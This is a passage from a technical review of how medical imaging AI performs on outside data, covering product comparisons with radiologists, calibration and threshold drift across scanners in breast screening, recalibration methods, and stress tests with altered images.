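The Dutch Project AIR had more favourable results. In *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction* (2024), van Leeuwen and colleagues tested seven products for detecting lung nodules on chest X-rays from 386 patients at Dutch hospitals. A chest radiologist determined the correct answers from CT scans, which show nodules far better than X-rays do. Seventeen human readers, who read a random part of the set, had a mean AUC of 0.81. Four of the seven products did better, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.93. Two other products estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, with typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 for the readers.

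These results may overstate how well products on the market perform as a whole. Only nine of the 17 eligible products took part, and a company that expects a poor result has good reason to stay out.

RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a larger comparison of mammography products, a Swedish study of three commercial systems on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 patients. At a specificity of 90%, the systems flagged up to 19.7% of future cancer patients six years before diagnosis, and up to 39.3% two years before. These are the best results at each interval, so they do not show how much the products differed. The 19.7% is only about twice what chance would produce, since a system that flagged people at random would catch 10% at that specificity. Comparing the systems with radiologists on these early mammograms would be unfair to the radiologists,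 because the study dates each cancer from when radiologists diagnosed it.

In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) tested Smarturgences, a program from the French company Milvue. It was the only one they found that could read X-rays of both bones and chests. They gave it ten mock versions of a British specialist exam, with 30 X-rays in each, and gave the same X-rays to 26 radiologists who had passed the real exam within the past year. The program's accuracy was 79.5% and the radiologists' was 84.8%. Its sensitivity was almost the same as theirs (83.6% against 84.1%), but its specificity was lower (75.2% against 87.3%).

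The 79.5% accuracy figure excludes 41 of the 300 X-rays, which the program could not interpret. Many showed body parts it was not certified to read, so excluding them is a fair way to judge the product. It is a less fair way to score an exam, and counting those X-rays as wrong answers lowers accuracy to 68.7%.

AI has since improved on exams of this kind. The college adopted a new format in 2025, and *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports a median score of 86.5 for the company's model, against a pass mark of 73.2. In the older format, the model passed 24.3% of the exam papers. Harrison.ai tested its own model, so an independent comparison is still needed.

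### A success and a failure from 2026

A 2026 study of prostate MRI is one of the broadest external validations so far. The model, PI-CAI-2B, is designed to detect clinically significant prostate cancer, meaning a tumour of a grade that usually needs close monitoring or treatment. Its developers trained it on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries, then tested it on men from three clinical trials whose data were not used in training. Hall (2026) reports in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* that the AUC was 86% in 476 men with suspected cancer, 89% in 1,108 men from a Swedish screening trial and 84% in 390 men from a British one.

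The model also seemed to beat radiologists by a wide margin. Its answers matched the final diagnosis for 83% of the men with suspected cancer, compared with 67.4% for radiologists. In the British screening trial, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%.

The study's protocol, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, shows why this margin is misleading. The radiologists' figures are estimates from an earlier experiment, in which 62 radiologists read scans of 400 other men. They agreed with the final diagnosis in 89.5% of the men who had significant cancer and 58.1% of those who did not. Both figures apply at the level of suspicion that normally counts as positive in men with suspected cancer. About 30% of the men in that trial had the disease, so Saha and colleagues weighted the two figures accordingly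 and expected an agreement of

0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

For the two screening trials, they repeated the calculation using the radiologists' results at the higher level of suspicion recommended as the cut-off for screening. The method assumes that, apart from the change in prevalence, radiologists would do as well on the new men as on the earlier ones.

The decision thresholds differed as well. Radiologists recommend a biopsy at a fairly low level of suspicion, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. For the model, the researchers used the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That rule gives the two kinds of error equal weight. The protocol includes a simulation of what the choice does to a model with an AUC of 0.85, when 30% of men have the disease:

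| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, estimated | 89.5% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Simulated model, threshold close to the radiologists' specificity | 90% | 57% | 67.0% |
| Same model, Youden threshold | 75% | 78% | 77.2% |

At a similar threshold, the simulated model is about as good as the radiologists. With the Youden threshold, the same model appears almost ten points better but misses a quarter of the cancers. More than half of the real model's 15.6-point lead could therefore come from the threshold alone. Saha and colleagues advise hospitals against using the Youden threshold. The published study concludes only that the model is comparable to radiologists, which is the correct interpretation of these numbers.

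Missing biopsies add further uncertainty. Doctors don't usually take a biopsy when the MRI looks normal, so 33% of the men with suspected cancer, 67% of those in the Swedish trial and 59% of those in the British one had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm that they were healthy. For these men, the researchers relied on at least two expert radiologists, who agreed that the scan showed nothing suspicious. If the experts and the model both missed a cancer, the model's answer was counted as correct.

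To correct the AUC for this, the protocol has the researchers fill in the missing diagnoses at random. They start with a 3% probability of significant cancer for each unconfirmed man and adjust it for his age and his level of PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate disease. They use these probabilities to draw a full set of diagnoses 100 times, calculate the AUC each time and take the average. This is better than assuming that every unconfirmed man is healthy, but the result partly depends on the 3% starting probability, especially in the Swedish trial.

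In the screening trials, the same model also had different effects in different places. At a threshold with higher specificity, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in the Swedish trial, but it more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the British trial, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. Van den Elsen (2026), in *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat*, similarly reports that a prostate AI matched the average radiologist, but its performance differed between hospitals.

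Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan in *CONTEXT-PCa* to test PI-CAI-2B, with its weights fixed, on routine scans from a London hospital group and then on five more outside collections. The PARADIGM trial will enrol 500 men in several countries (MedImaging, *International study assesses AI for prostate cancer MRI interpretation*). Doctors will biopsy areas that either the AI or a radiologist finds suspicious. The biopsies will show how often the AI is right when it flags an area the radiologist did not, but not how many cancers both miss.

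Brader and colleagues tested a breast MRI model on 158 women from outside its training data, 21 of whom had cancer. The model was trained on 12,241 examinations. Hall (2026) reports in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* that the model's AUC was 76.7%, compared with 91.3% for the radiologists who had assessed the women in routine care.

The model found 19 of the 21 cancers (a sensitivity of 90.5%), and the radiologists found 20 (95.2%). A difference of one patient is very weak evidence that the radiologists were more sensitive. But the model raised about twice as many false alarms, flagging about 62 of the 137 women without cancer, while the radiologists flagged about 31.

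The small number of cancers also makes the AUC uncertain. A standard approximation, by Hanley and McNeil, gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 89% for the model. The model is therefore very likely worse than the radiologists, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it is slightly or far worse.

The training labels may be one reason for the poor result. The breast model learned to predict BI-RADS categories, the standard levels of suspicion that radiologists assign to breast images, rather than confirmed diagnoses, so it may have learned the radiologists' inconsistencies along with their skill. Hall also reports an internal AUC of 91.3%, but for separating low from high BI-RADS categories, which is a different task from finding cancer. The difference between that figure and 76.7% therefore does not measure a loss on outside data.

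The two studies also used different standards for success. The breast model was compared with the actual readings of the same women, while the prostate model was compared mainly with an estimate for an average radiologist who had read other men's scans. If the prostate study had used the original readings as its main comparison, the doubling of unnecessary biopsies in Sweden would have been much more prominent. The prostate model still has the stronger evidence, with nearly 2,000 men from three trials, but the two models differ less than the headlines suggest.

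### What a change in score can mean

A model may score lower on outside data because its internal score was too high, even if it has not become worse at its task. Developers who try several versions and report the best one have usually picked one that was somewhat lucky on the internal test, and near-copies of training images in the internal test set can add many more points. Such a model's score falls at a new hospital even if the scanners and patients are the same.

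Chance also affects the external score, and Yu and colleagues note that the outside datasets were typically the smaller ones. By the Hanley and McNeil approximation, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 tested on 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients will score 0.85 or less about 6% of the time. The review would count that drop as at least a modest decrease. But chance raises scores as often as it lowers them, so if it were the only cause, about half of the 86 models would have done better on outside data. At most 16 did, so chance can explain part of the scatter but not the general decline.

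Publication bias probably hides some of the worst results. Kelly and colleagues suspect it because so many of the papers they reviewed reported high performance, both internally and externally. This is weak evidence on its own, since good models would produce the same pattern, but the suspicion is reasonable because a team whose model fails at a second hospital can leave that hospital out of the paper. Publication bias can also favor poor results, since independent researchers who find that a widely used product fails have an interesting result and good reason to publish it.

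Some outside datasets are too easy. In Yu and colleagues' review, the model with the largest gain on outside data was tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that included very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues also warn that text or a marker in an image can reveal the diagnosis, a problem related to the hospital-specific cues that Zech and colleagues studied in pneumonia models. A model that scores well on outside data can also be unreliable when the images change slightly. One bone-age model did well on outside images but gave different answers when researchers rotated them or changed their brightness.

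Spectrum effects can also lower the AUC without any fault in the model. Suppose a prostate model has an AUC of 0.90 when the comparison is with men who have no cancer at all, and 0.70 when it is with men who have a low-grade tumour that doesn't need treatment. If w is the share of the comparison group with a low-grade tumour, then

AUC = (1 − w) × 0.90 + w × 0.70

The AUC is 0.86 at a clinic where w is 20% and 0.78 at one where w is 60%, although the model's performance on each kind of patient is the same at both clinics.

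In Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, a program for prostate MRI had an AUC of 81.3% in 600 men, but a significantly lower one in men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor their low-risk cancer instead of treating it. The AUC may be lower in these men because the program has to tell a harmless tumour from a dangerous one, which is harder than telling a tumour from healthy tissue. For a hospital that wants to use the program on such men, the lower figure is the relevant one.

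Researchers can partly separate the effect of the images from the effect of the patients by comparing two scans of the same person. In *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) used men who had one scan from another hospital and one from the researchers' own. The model performed modestly on the outside scans. It did better when the tumours were larger and when the diffusion-weighted images were of better quality, so both case mix and image quality seem to matter. Pairing works best when the two scans are close together in time, because a tumour can grow between them.

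Human readers also find some sets of images harder than others, so a model's score means little without theirs. Smarturgences scored 76.0% on one mock exam and 75.0% on the next. On the first, the radiologists averaged 90.6%, and the program ranked 26th of 27 candidates. On the second, they averaged only 76.9%, none of the 26 radiologists passed, and the program ranked 18th.

Only 31% of the papers in Kelly and colleagues' review compared the model with radiologists. Where researchers have made this comparison on outside data, models have often done well. Health Imaging describes an earlier review that selected studies with clear reporting and outside patients, and found that deep learning and health professionals had equivalent sensitivity and specificity. This is compatible with the drops in performance in the other reviews, because a model can do several points worse at a new hospital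 and still match the doctors who read the same images.

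## Calibration and decision thresholds at a new site

Many of the external tests described so far measured a model's AUC, but a hospital runs its model at one threshold. That threshold can fail at a new site even if the AUC stays the same.

### Same AUC, twice the false alarms

Suppose a model's scores for healthy patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and its scores for diseased patients a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 1.28. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

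specificity = Φ(1.28) = 0.90

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(1.28 − 2) = 0.76

AUC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

The √2 is there because the AUC compares two patients, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2. Now the hospital buys a scanner whose images add 0.5 to every score:

| | Old scanner, threshold 1.28 | New scanner, threshold 1.28 | New scanner, threshold 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
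| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10% | 22% | 10% |

The AUC is unchanged, but false alarms have more than doubled. The gain in sensitivity does not make up for this when the disease is rare. Among 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease, the hospital would find about one more case and raise about 116 more false alarms. A scanner that lowered every score by 0.5 would be more dangerous, because sensitivity would drop to 0.59 and staff might mistake the fall in false alarms for an improvement.

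A change in prevalence changes the positive predictive value but not sensitivity or specificity. On the old scanner, the positive predictive value is about 46% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and about 7% in a clinic where 1% do.

The probability of disease at a given score also changes. In this example, the odds of disease at score s are the odds in the whole clinic multiplied by e^(2s − 2). A patient who scores exactly 1.28 has a 16% chance of disease in the first clinic and a 1.7% chance in the second. If the model's probabilities were learned in the first clinic, it will report a 16% risk for a patient with this score in the second, more than nine times the actual risk.

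### Measuring calibration

The simplest check of whether a model's probabilities match actual outcomes is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the number the model predicts, which is the sum of its probabilities for all patients. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average.

Two further measures use the log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is the model's stated probability, the analyst fits two equations to the new site's patients:

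logit P(disease) = a + logit(p)

logit P(disease) = c + b × logit(p)

The calibration intercept, a, is ideally 0, and the calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. A negative intercept means the stated probabilities are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, overstating high risks and understating low ones. Overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in its training data, typically causes this.

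In the worked example, the fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% gives an intercept of −2.4. The new scanner gives an intercept of −1, because it adds 0.5 to the score, which adds 1 to the log odds. The slope stays at 1 in both cases. A nonzero intercept can therefore result from either change, and it doesn't show which one occurred. The distinction matters because only the new scanner altered sensitivity and specificity.

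*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these measures with ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 new patients, its AUC was 0.91 and its calibration slope was 0.93, both good results. But the calibration intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. With that intercept, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%.

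The prevalence at a new site is not enough to predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk there. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for narrowed heart arteries that was developed on patients with a disease prevalence of 31%. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher prevalence there (44%) would suggest underestimation.

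A model can have a calibration intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 and still give inaccurate probabilities over part of its range. A reliability curve, or calibration plot, can show this by plotting the share of patients who have the disease against the predicted probability. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. To draw the curve, the analyst groups patients by predicted probability or fits a smooth curve. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, and consider it defensible to calculate only the intercept and slope in smaller datasets. The curve also averages over all patients with the same predicted probability. If a model overestimates risk in young women and underestimates it in older women, the errors can cancel out, and only separate curves by age would show them.

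Machine-learning papers often condense the grouped curve into the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |average stated probability in group k − share with the disease in group k|

Here n_k is the number of patients in group k and N is the total. Take two invented models, each tested on 1,000 patients:

| | 800 low-risk patients: stated / actual | 200 high-risk patients: stated / actual | ECE | Slope |
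|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% / 5% | 52% / 40% | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 5% / 2% | 40% / 52% | 0.048 | 1.56 |

Models A and B have the same ECE, although A's predictions are too extreme and B's are too cautious. Both also predict the correct total of 120 diseased patients, so checking the average prediction would not reveal either problem. The ECE also depends on how the analyst defines the groups, and it can be misleadingly small for a rare disease. If 1% of patients are diseased, a model that gives everyone a probability of zero has an ECE of only 0.01.

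A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A program that gave every patient the clinic's average risk would have a calibration intercept of 0, an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. But among models that rank patients about equally well, calibration can determine which is safer to use. The Framingham heart-risk score overestimated risk in British men. In an external validation on two million patients, its AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.771 for QRISK2, which was well calibrated. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110.

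Calibration is also a concern outside routine cases and for models that answer in text. The skin cancer models, for example, were highly confident about conditions missing from their training data. For models that answer in text, the radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0 scores their stated confidence.

### What happened to thresholds in breast screening

Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from breast screening. Screening services examine tens of thousands of women in a similar way and know their recall rate, the share they call back for further tests.

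In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran Mia, a commercial program, on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. All the mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions units, on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. The AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold the company had specified in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

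The company set a new threshold using local cases, which exposed a second problem. On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on the date the machine's software was upgraded. At the new threshold, monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Mia had not changed, and the upgrade had no comparable effect on the first human reader. The company then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new, on a scale from 0 to 1.

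The researchers tested the two new thresholds on 45,444 examinations they had held back. Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, which meant about 16,000 fewer recalls, and it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, down from 298. Its recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, but the first reader had flagged only 261 of these cancers.

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on 9,266 women at 12 sites without letting the results affect their care. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in an earlier test on stored images. But the researchers had set the thresholds for the two screening services using images from around 2016, and by late 2023 those thresholds were too low. The system would have recalled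 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised both thresholds to bring the system's recall rate to no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the target. At the second service it fell to 10% while the first reader was recalling 4.7%, so it missed the target by more than three points. Recall rates varied widely from week to week, so two weeks of data were a weak basis for a new threshold.

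Changes in equipment probably explain part of the drift. In the stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic machine. But human readers had also become more selective over the years, and the mix of patients had changed, so equipment can't explain all of the drift.

A single threshold can also fail within one screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial program ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and adjusting for age and breast density did not remove the differences.

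With a single score threshold of 23 for all machines, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. It found 67 of 74 cancers on the Siemens machines and 23 of 35 on the Philips machines. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and increased the number of cancers found on the Philips machines from 23 to 27 of 35.

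Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines remained poor, and suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines. Their results only partly support this. Blum and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which on the Philips machines gave a specificity of 92%, higher than on the others. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on the Philips machines, only two or three percentage points lower than on the others. A lower threshold would probably have found more of the Philips cancers but caused more false alarms.

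Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. All three did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips images are not generally harder for AI. The main experiment measured the effect of setting the decision threshold on the wrong group of women. When the researchers set it on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. When they set it on Philips images and applied it to GE images, false positives fell by 39% to 78%, but the systems also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

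The patients used to set the threshold mattered too. When Schurz and colleagues left out women with the densest breasts, a small part of the data, the AUC did not change significantly, but the new threshold produced 27% to 35% more false positives in the full population. Setting the threshold only on women in their forties more than doubled false positives in all three systems. A company that used whatever images it had could easily make either mistake.

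### Correcting a model at a new site

The most direct remedy is to move the threshold. A hospital that has local patients with known diagnoses can calculate sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, but choosing one is a medical judgment. If the probabilities are well calibrated, choosing a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives for each true positive. At 10%, that is up to nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. For ADNEX, clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer treated.

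The main difficulty is finding enough patients with the disease. In the London study, screening found cancer in 0.79% of women, so finding 200 cancers would take about 25,000 examinations. The Grampian team avoided this problem by giving the company an enriched sample of images from 200 women with confirmed cancer and 12,000 other women, 4,000 of whom were confirmed as cancer-free by later follow-up.

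A hospital that can't wait for diagnoses can aim for a recall rate instead, as in London. It sets the threshold so that the desired share of women score above it. With 500 women and a true recall rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually be within 2.6 percentage points of the true rate. But the recall rate does not show whether the women recalled are the ones with cancer. If the model had become worse at ranking women by risk, the hospital could hit its target and still miss more cancers than before.

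Recalibration corrects the stated probabilities, which moving the threshold leaves unchanged. In logistic recalibration, the analyst fits c and b in the slope equation above to local patients with known diagnoses and replaces each stated probability with the one the equation gives. With little data, correcting only the intercept is safer. Neither version changes the AUC as long as b is positive, because the patients stay in the same order.

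If only the prevalence has changed, recalibration needs no local images at all. For a disease that is either present or absent, the correction adds the same amount to everyone's log odds:

new logit = old logit + logit(new prevalence) − logit(old prevalence)

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a model for each task, then altered the mix of test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, did not keep the models calibrated. With two classes, for example, it cannot change a predicted probability of 50%, because the log odds are zero and zero divided by any number is still zero. But if a model was trained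 on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and is then used where there are ten healthy patients for each diseased one, a predicted 50% probability of disease should become 9%.

Godau and colleagues tested recalibration in an experiment that changed only the prevalence. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the classes by their expected frequency kept calibration error close to zero. On two-class tasks, this reduced wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration, and it still worked when the estimated prevalence was slightly off. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer. Few researchers seem to take this into account, since only one of the 53 papers that Godau and colleagues examined explicitly mentioned recalibration. A real hospital may also have a different scanner, which the experiment did not test.

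Score alignment is a remedy for a changed scanner. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that needs images from the new scanner but no diagnoses. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that makes Mia. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on patients from the old scanner and on patients from the new one, and sort each set of scores.
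2. Match the two sets by rank, so that the score exceeded by 5% of patients on the new scanner corresponds to the score exceeded by 5% on the old one, and so on along the whole range.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner to its old equivalent, and keep the old threshold.

The threshold of a research model for mammography was set on a Hologic machine so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. On machines from three other makers, the model still ranked patients well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. Performance at this threshold was worst on an IMS Giotto machine, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.30. Alignment raised this value to 0.65. On the Siemens and GE machines, the value hardly changed, and alignment mainly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

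About 250 patients from the new scanner were enough for the alignment, and 1,000 from the original scanner gave stable results. Alignment also reduced the ECE from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. Alignment has an advantage over separate thresholds for each scanner, which require radiologists to remember that a score of 30 is alarming on one scanner and ordinary on another.

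The method assumes that the share of diseased patients is about the same for both scanners, and it can do harm if it isn't. In the worked example, suppose the scanner stays the same but the share of diseased patients rises from 10% to 30%. At the old threshold, the model would flag 30% of patients. Alignment would lower this to 17%, the share flagged in the original clinic, because it corrects for the extra disease as if it were a scanner fault. Sensitivity would fall from 76% to about 50%, so the model would miss about half of the diseased patients.

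The prevalence correction works only if the scanner is unchanged, and alignment works only if prevalence is unchanged. A new hospital may well differ in both, in which case someone has to check the diagnoses of at least some local patients. Screening is easier because about 99% of women are healthy. Extra cancers can hardly cause a large shift in the median score, so the equipment or the mix of healthy women must have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes.

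### Testing the corrected model

Sensitivity measured on the patients used to choose a threshold tends to overestimate sensitivity on new patients. Suppose a hospital has 20 local cancers and sets the threshold just below the third-lowest score among them, so that the model finds 18 of the 20 and measured sensitivity is 90%. Across such hospitals, true sensitivity on new patients will average about 86%, and in 95% of them it will lie between 68% and 97%. With 200 cancers and a threshold set to find 180 of them, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%.

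Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to set aside a separate test group, so they measured the performance of the Swiss thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them. The figure of 27 of 35 cancers found on the Philips machines is therefore probably somewhat optimistic. The Grampian results are more reliable because they come from examinations not used to set the thresholds, although the machines and the period were the same.

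Recalibration with local diagnoses carries the same risk, because the fitted intercept and slope partly reflect chance. The prevalence correction avoids that risk but relies on assumptions about the new site that may be false. Godau and colleagues therefore end their procedure with an external validation on data from the new site. This validation has to cover the whole chain, including the scanner, model, correction and threshold, because a fault in any of them can change who gets a positive result.

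A change to a machine's settings or to the AI software is a reason to recheck a threshold that has already passed testing. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, audited machines across the UK because AI software may work less well on images acquired or processed with unfamiliar settings. Companies also update the AI itself, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes, and a new version may score the same image differently.

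Continuous alignment leaves no fixed version to test, because the conversion from new scores to old ones keeps changing. Roschewitz and colleagues instead tested the procedure on a simulated screening site that refits the alignment each week using the previous two weeks of patients. They then sharpened all the images to imitate a software upgrade, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity recovered quickly. A real upgrade might do more than sharpen images, so a hospital would still need to compare the model's results with confirmed diagnoses from time to time.

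## Stress tests with altered and computer-generated images

In many stress tests, researchers alter images they already have and check whether the model's answers change. The alterations range from rotating a photograph to having a second AI model redraw an X-ray as another company's machine might have taken it. Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened stored mammograms to imitate a scanner upgrade at their simulated screening site, which avoided the risk of waiting for a real upgrade and discovering on patients whether the model still worked.

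### How the test works

The researchers collect images with known diagnoses and fix the model and its decision threshold. They choose an alteration that should not affect the diagnosis, such as rotating a photograph of a mole, and run the model on each original and its altered copy. They then count the images whose two scores lie on opposite sides of the threshold:

share of changed decisions = images whose score crosses the threshold / all images tested

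With a threshold of 20%, a drop in a mole's score from 24% to 17% counts as a changed decision, but a drop from 70% to 45% doesn't, because the model flags the mole both times.

Every copy shows the same mole, so if the model gives opposite answers for two copies, one must be wrong. Researchers can therefore detect inconsistency even in images nobody has diagnosed, and need the diagnosis only to tell which answer was wrong. But a model that misses the same melanoma in every copy is consistent, so this test can't replace a test of accuracy.

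If each image has many altered copies, the result depends heavily on how the researchers count. They can count an image as unreliable if any of its copies gets a different answer, or they can average over the copies. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, take the average. For an image x and a random alteration δ no larger than a set limit, they define

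R(x) = P(the model classifies x + δ correctly)

Suppose researchers make 20 altered copies of a photograph of each of 100 moles, and a model changes its answer on one copy for each of 20 moles. Counting a mole as unreliable if any of its copies changes the answer gives a rate of 20%, but the model changed its answer on only 1% of the copies. The second figure is closer to the risk for a patient who has one photograph taken.

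Average accuracy on altered images can be poor. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that classified unaltered images of bowel tissue with 90.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 77.0% on copies with altered colour saturation and to 40.2% on copies with motion blur.

Whether an alteration leaves the diagnosis intact depends on the disease. Mirroring an image is harmless for a mole, but in a chest X-ray it puts the heart on the wrong side, as happens in a rare condition. Strong blur can erase a small lung nodule, and a model that then reports no nodule has described the picture correctly. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that colour is a diagnostic criterion when doctors examine skin through a magnifying dermatoscope. A large change of colour could therefore alter the evidence for melanoma.

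### Melanoma classifiers at dermatologist level

The best-known early test of this kind is by Young and colleagues, who trained several models to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. The models did as well as dermatologists by the usual measures. The researchers then proposed that, for clinical use, a model should separate melanomas from moles in the patients it is meant for, give reliable confidence estimates, and keep its predictions stable when images vary as they do in routine practice.

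The researchers used seven test sets, five of them from settings that had supplied no training images. Three sets contained only images selected for quality. The others came from ordinary clinics and included 101 lesions that a San Francisco veterans' hospital had photographed for remote diagnosis. Fourteen dermatologists judged those lesions, and the researchers set the model's threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where its sensitivity matched the dermatologists'.

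The main model met the first requirement. Its AUC was somewhat lower on the clinics' pictures than on the selected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It did not meet the second. Even after the researchers corrected its probabilities with temperature scaling, its results on the development data implied an accuracy of 90.7% on the veterans' photographs, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. It was also too confident about the two skin diseases absent from its training, described in the first section, though less confident than it was about moles. Young and colleagues trained other models that could decline to answer, but these declined no more often on the unfamiliar diseases than on melanomas.

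To test the third requirement, the researchers first used existing photographs. Clinics often take several pictures of a lesion in one visit, from different angles or distances. Of the 79 lesions in the veterans' set with more than one picture, 24 (30%) scored above the threshold in one picture and below it in another. This is the most convincing result in the study because the differences between pictures arose in actual clinic visits. However, the study has no comparable result for the dermatologists, who saw only the one or two best pictures of each lesion and so had little chance to contradict themselves.

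The researchers also rotated and flipped the images and changed their brightness and contrast. In the veterans' set, 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) received inconsistent answers. Across the test sets, these alterations caused wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. A lesion counted if a single altered copy crossed the threshold, so trying more rotations would have raised the figures. The sets were also small, and the 95% interval for 16 of 101 lesions runs from about 10% to 24%.

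These were research models from around 2020, and Young and colleagues did not intend them for clinics. They were trained on two diagnoses and tested mostly on older white patients. The results are now a mainly historical estimate of how often skin models fail, but later researchers adopted the method, including for a product that doctors could use.

### A bone-age model and upside-down hands

Doctors estimate how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand, and compare this "bone age" with the child's real age to detect growth disorders. In 2017 the company 16Bit won an international competition to automate the estimate, and later offered its model free in a web browser. In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) summarise a stress test of the browser version, which is no longer publicly available.

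*Stress testing deep learning models building resilient radiology models* reports tests of the model on 1,425 X-rays from the competition and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, which the model had never been trained on. The error on unaltered images was about the same in both collections, so the model passed external validation. The researchers then made 21 kinds of altered copies, including rotated, flipped, brightened and low-resolution ones. Fifteen of these alterations changed the average error significantly.

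The largest published effect came from turning the hand upside down. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that the average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months, and the average estimate fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months. Errors large enough to change the diagnosis became 30% more common. The researchers classed development as delayed or advanced if bone age was more than two standard deviations from normal for the child's real age.

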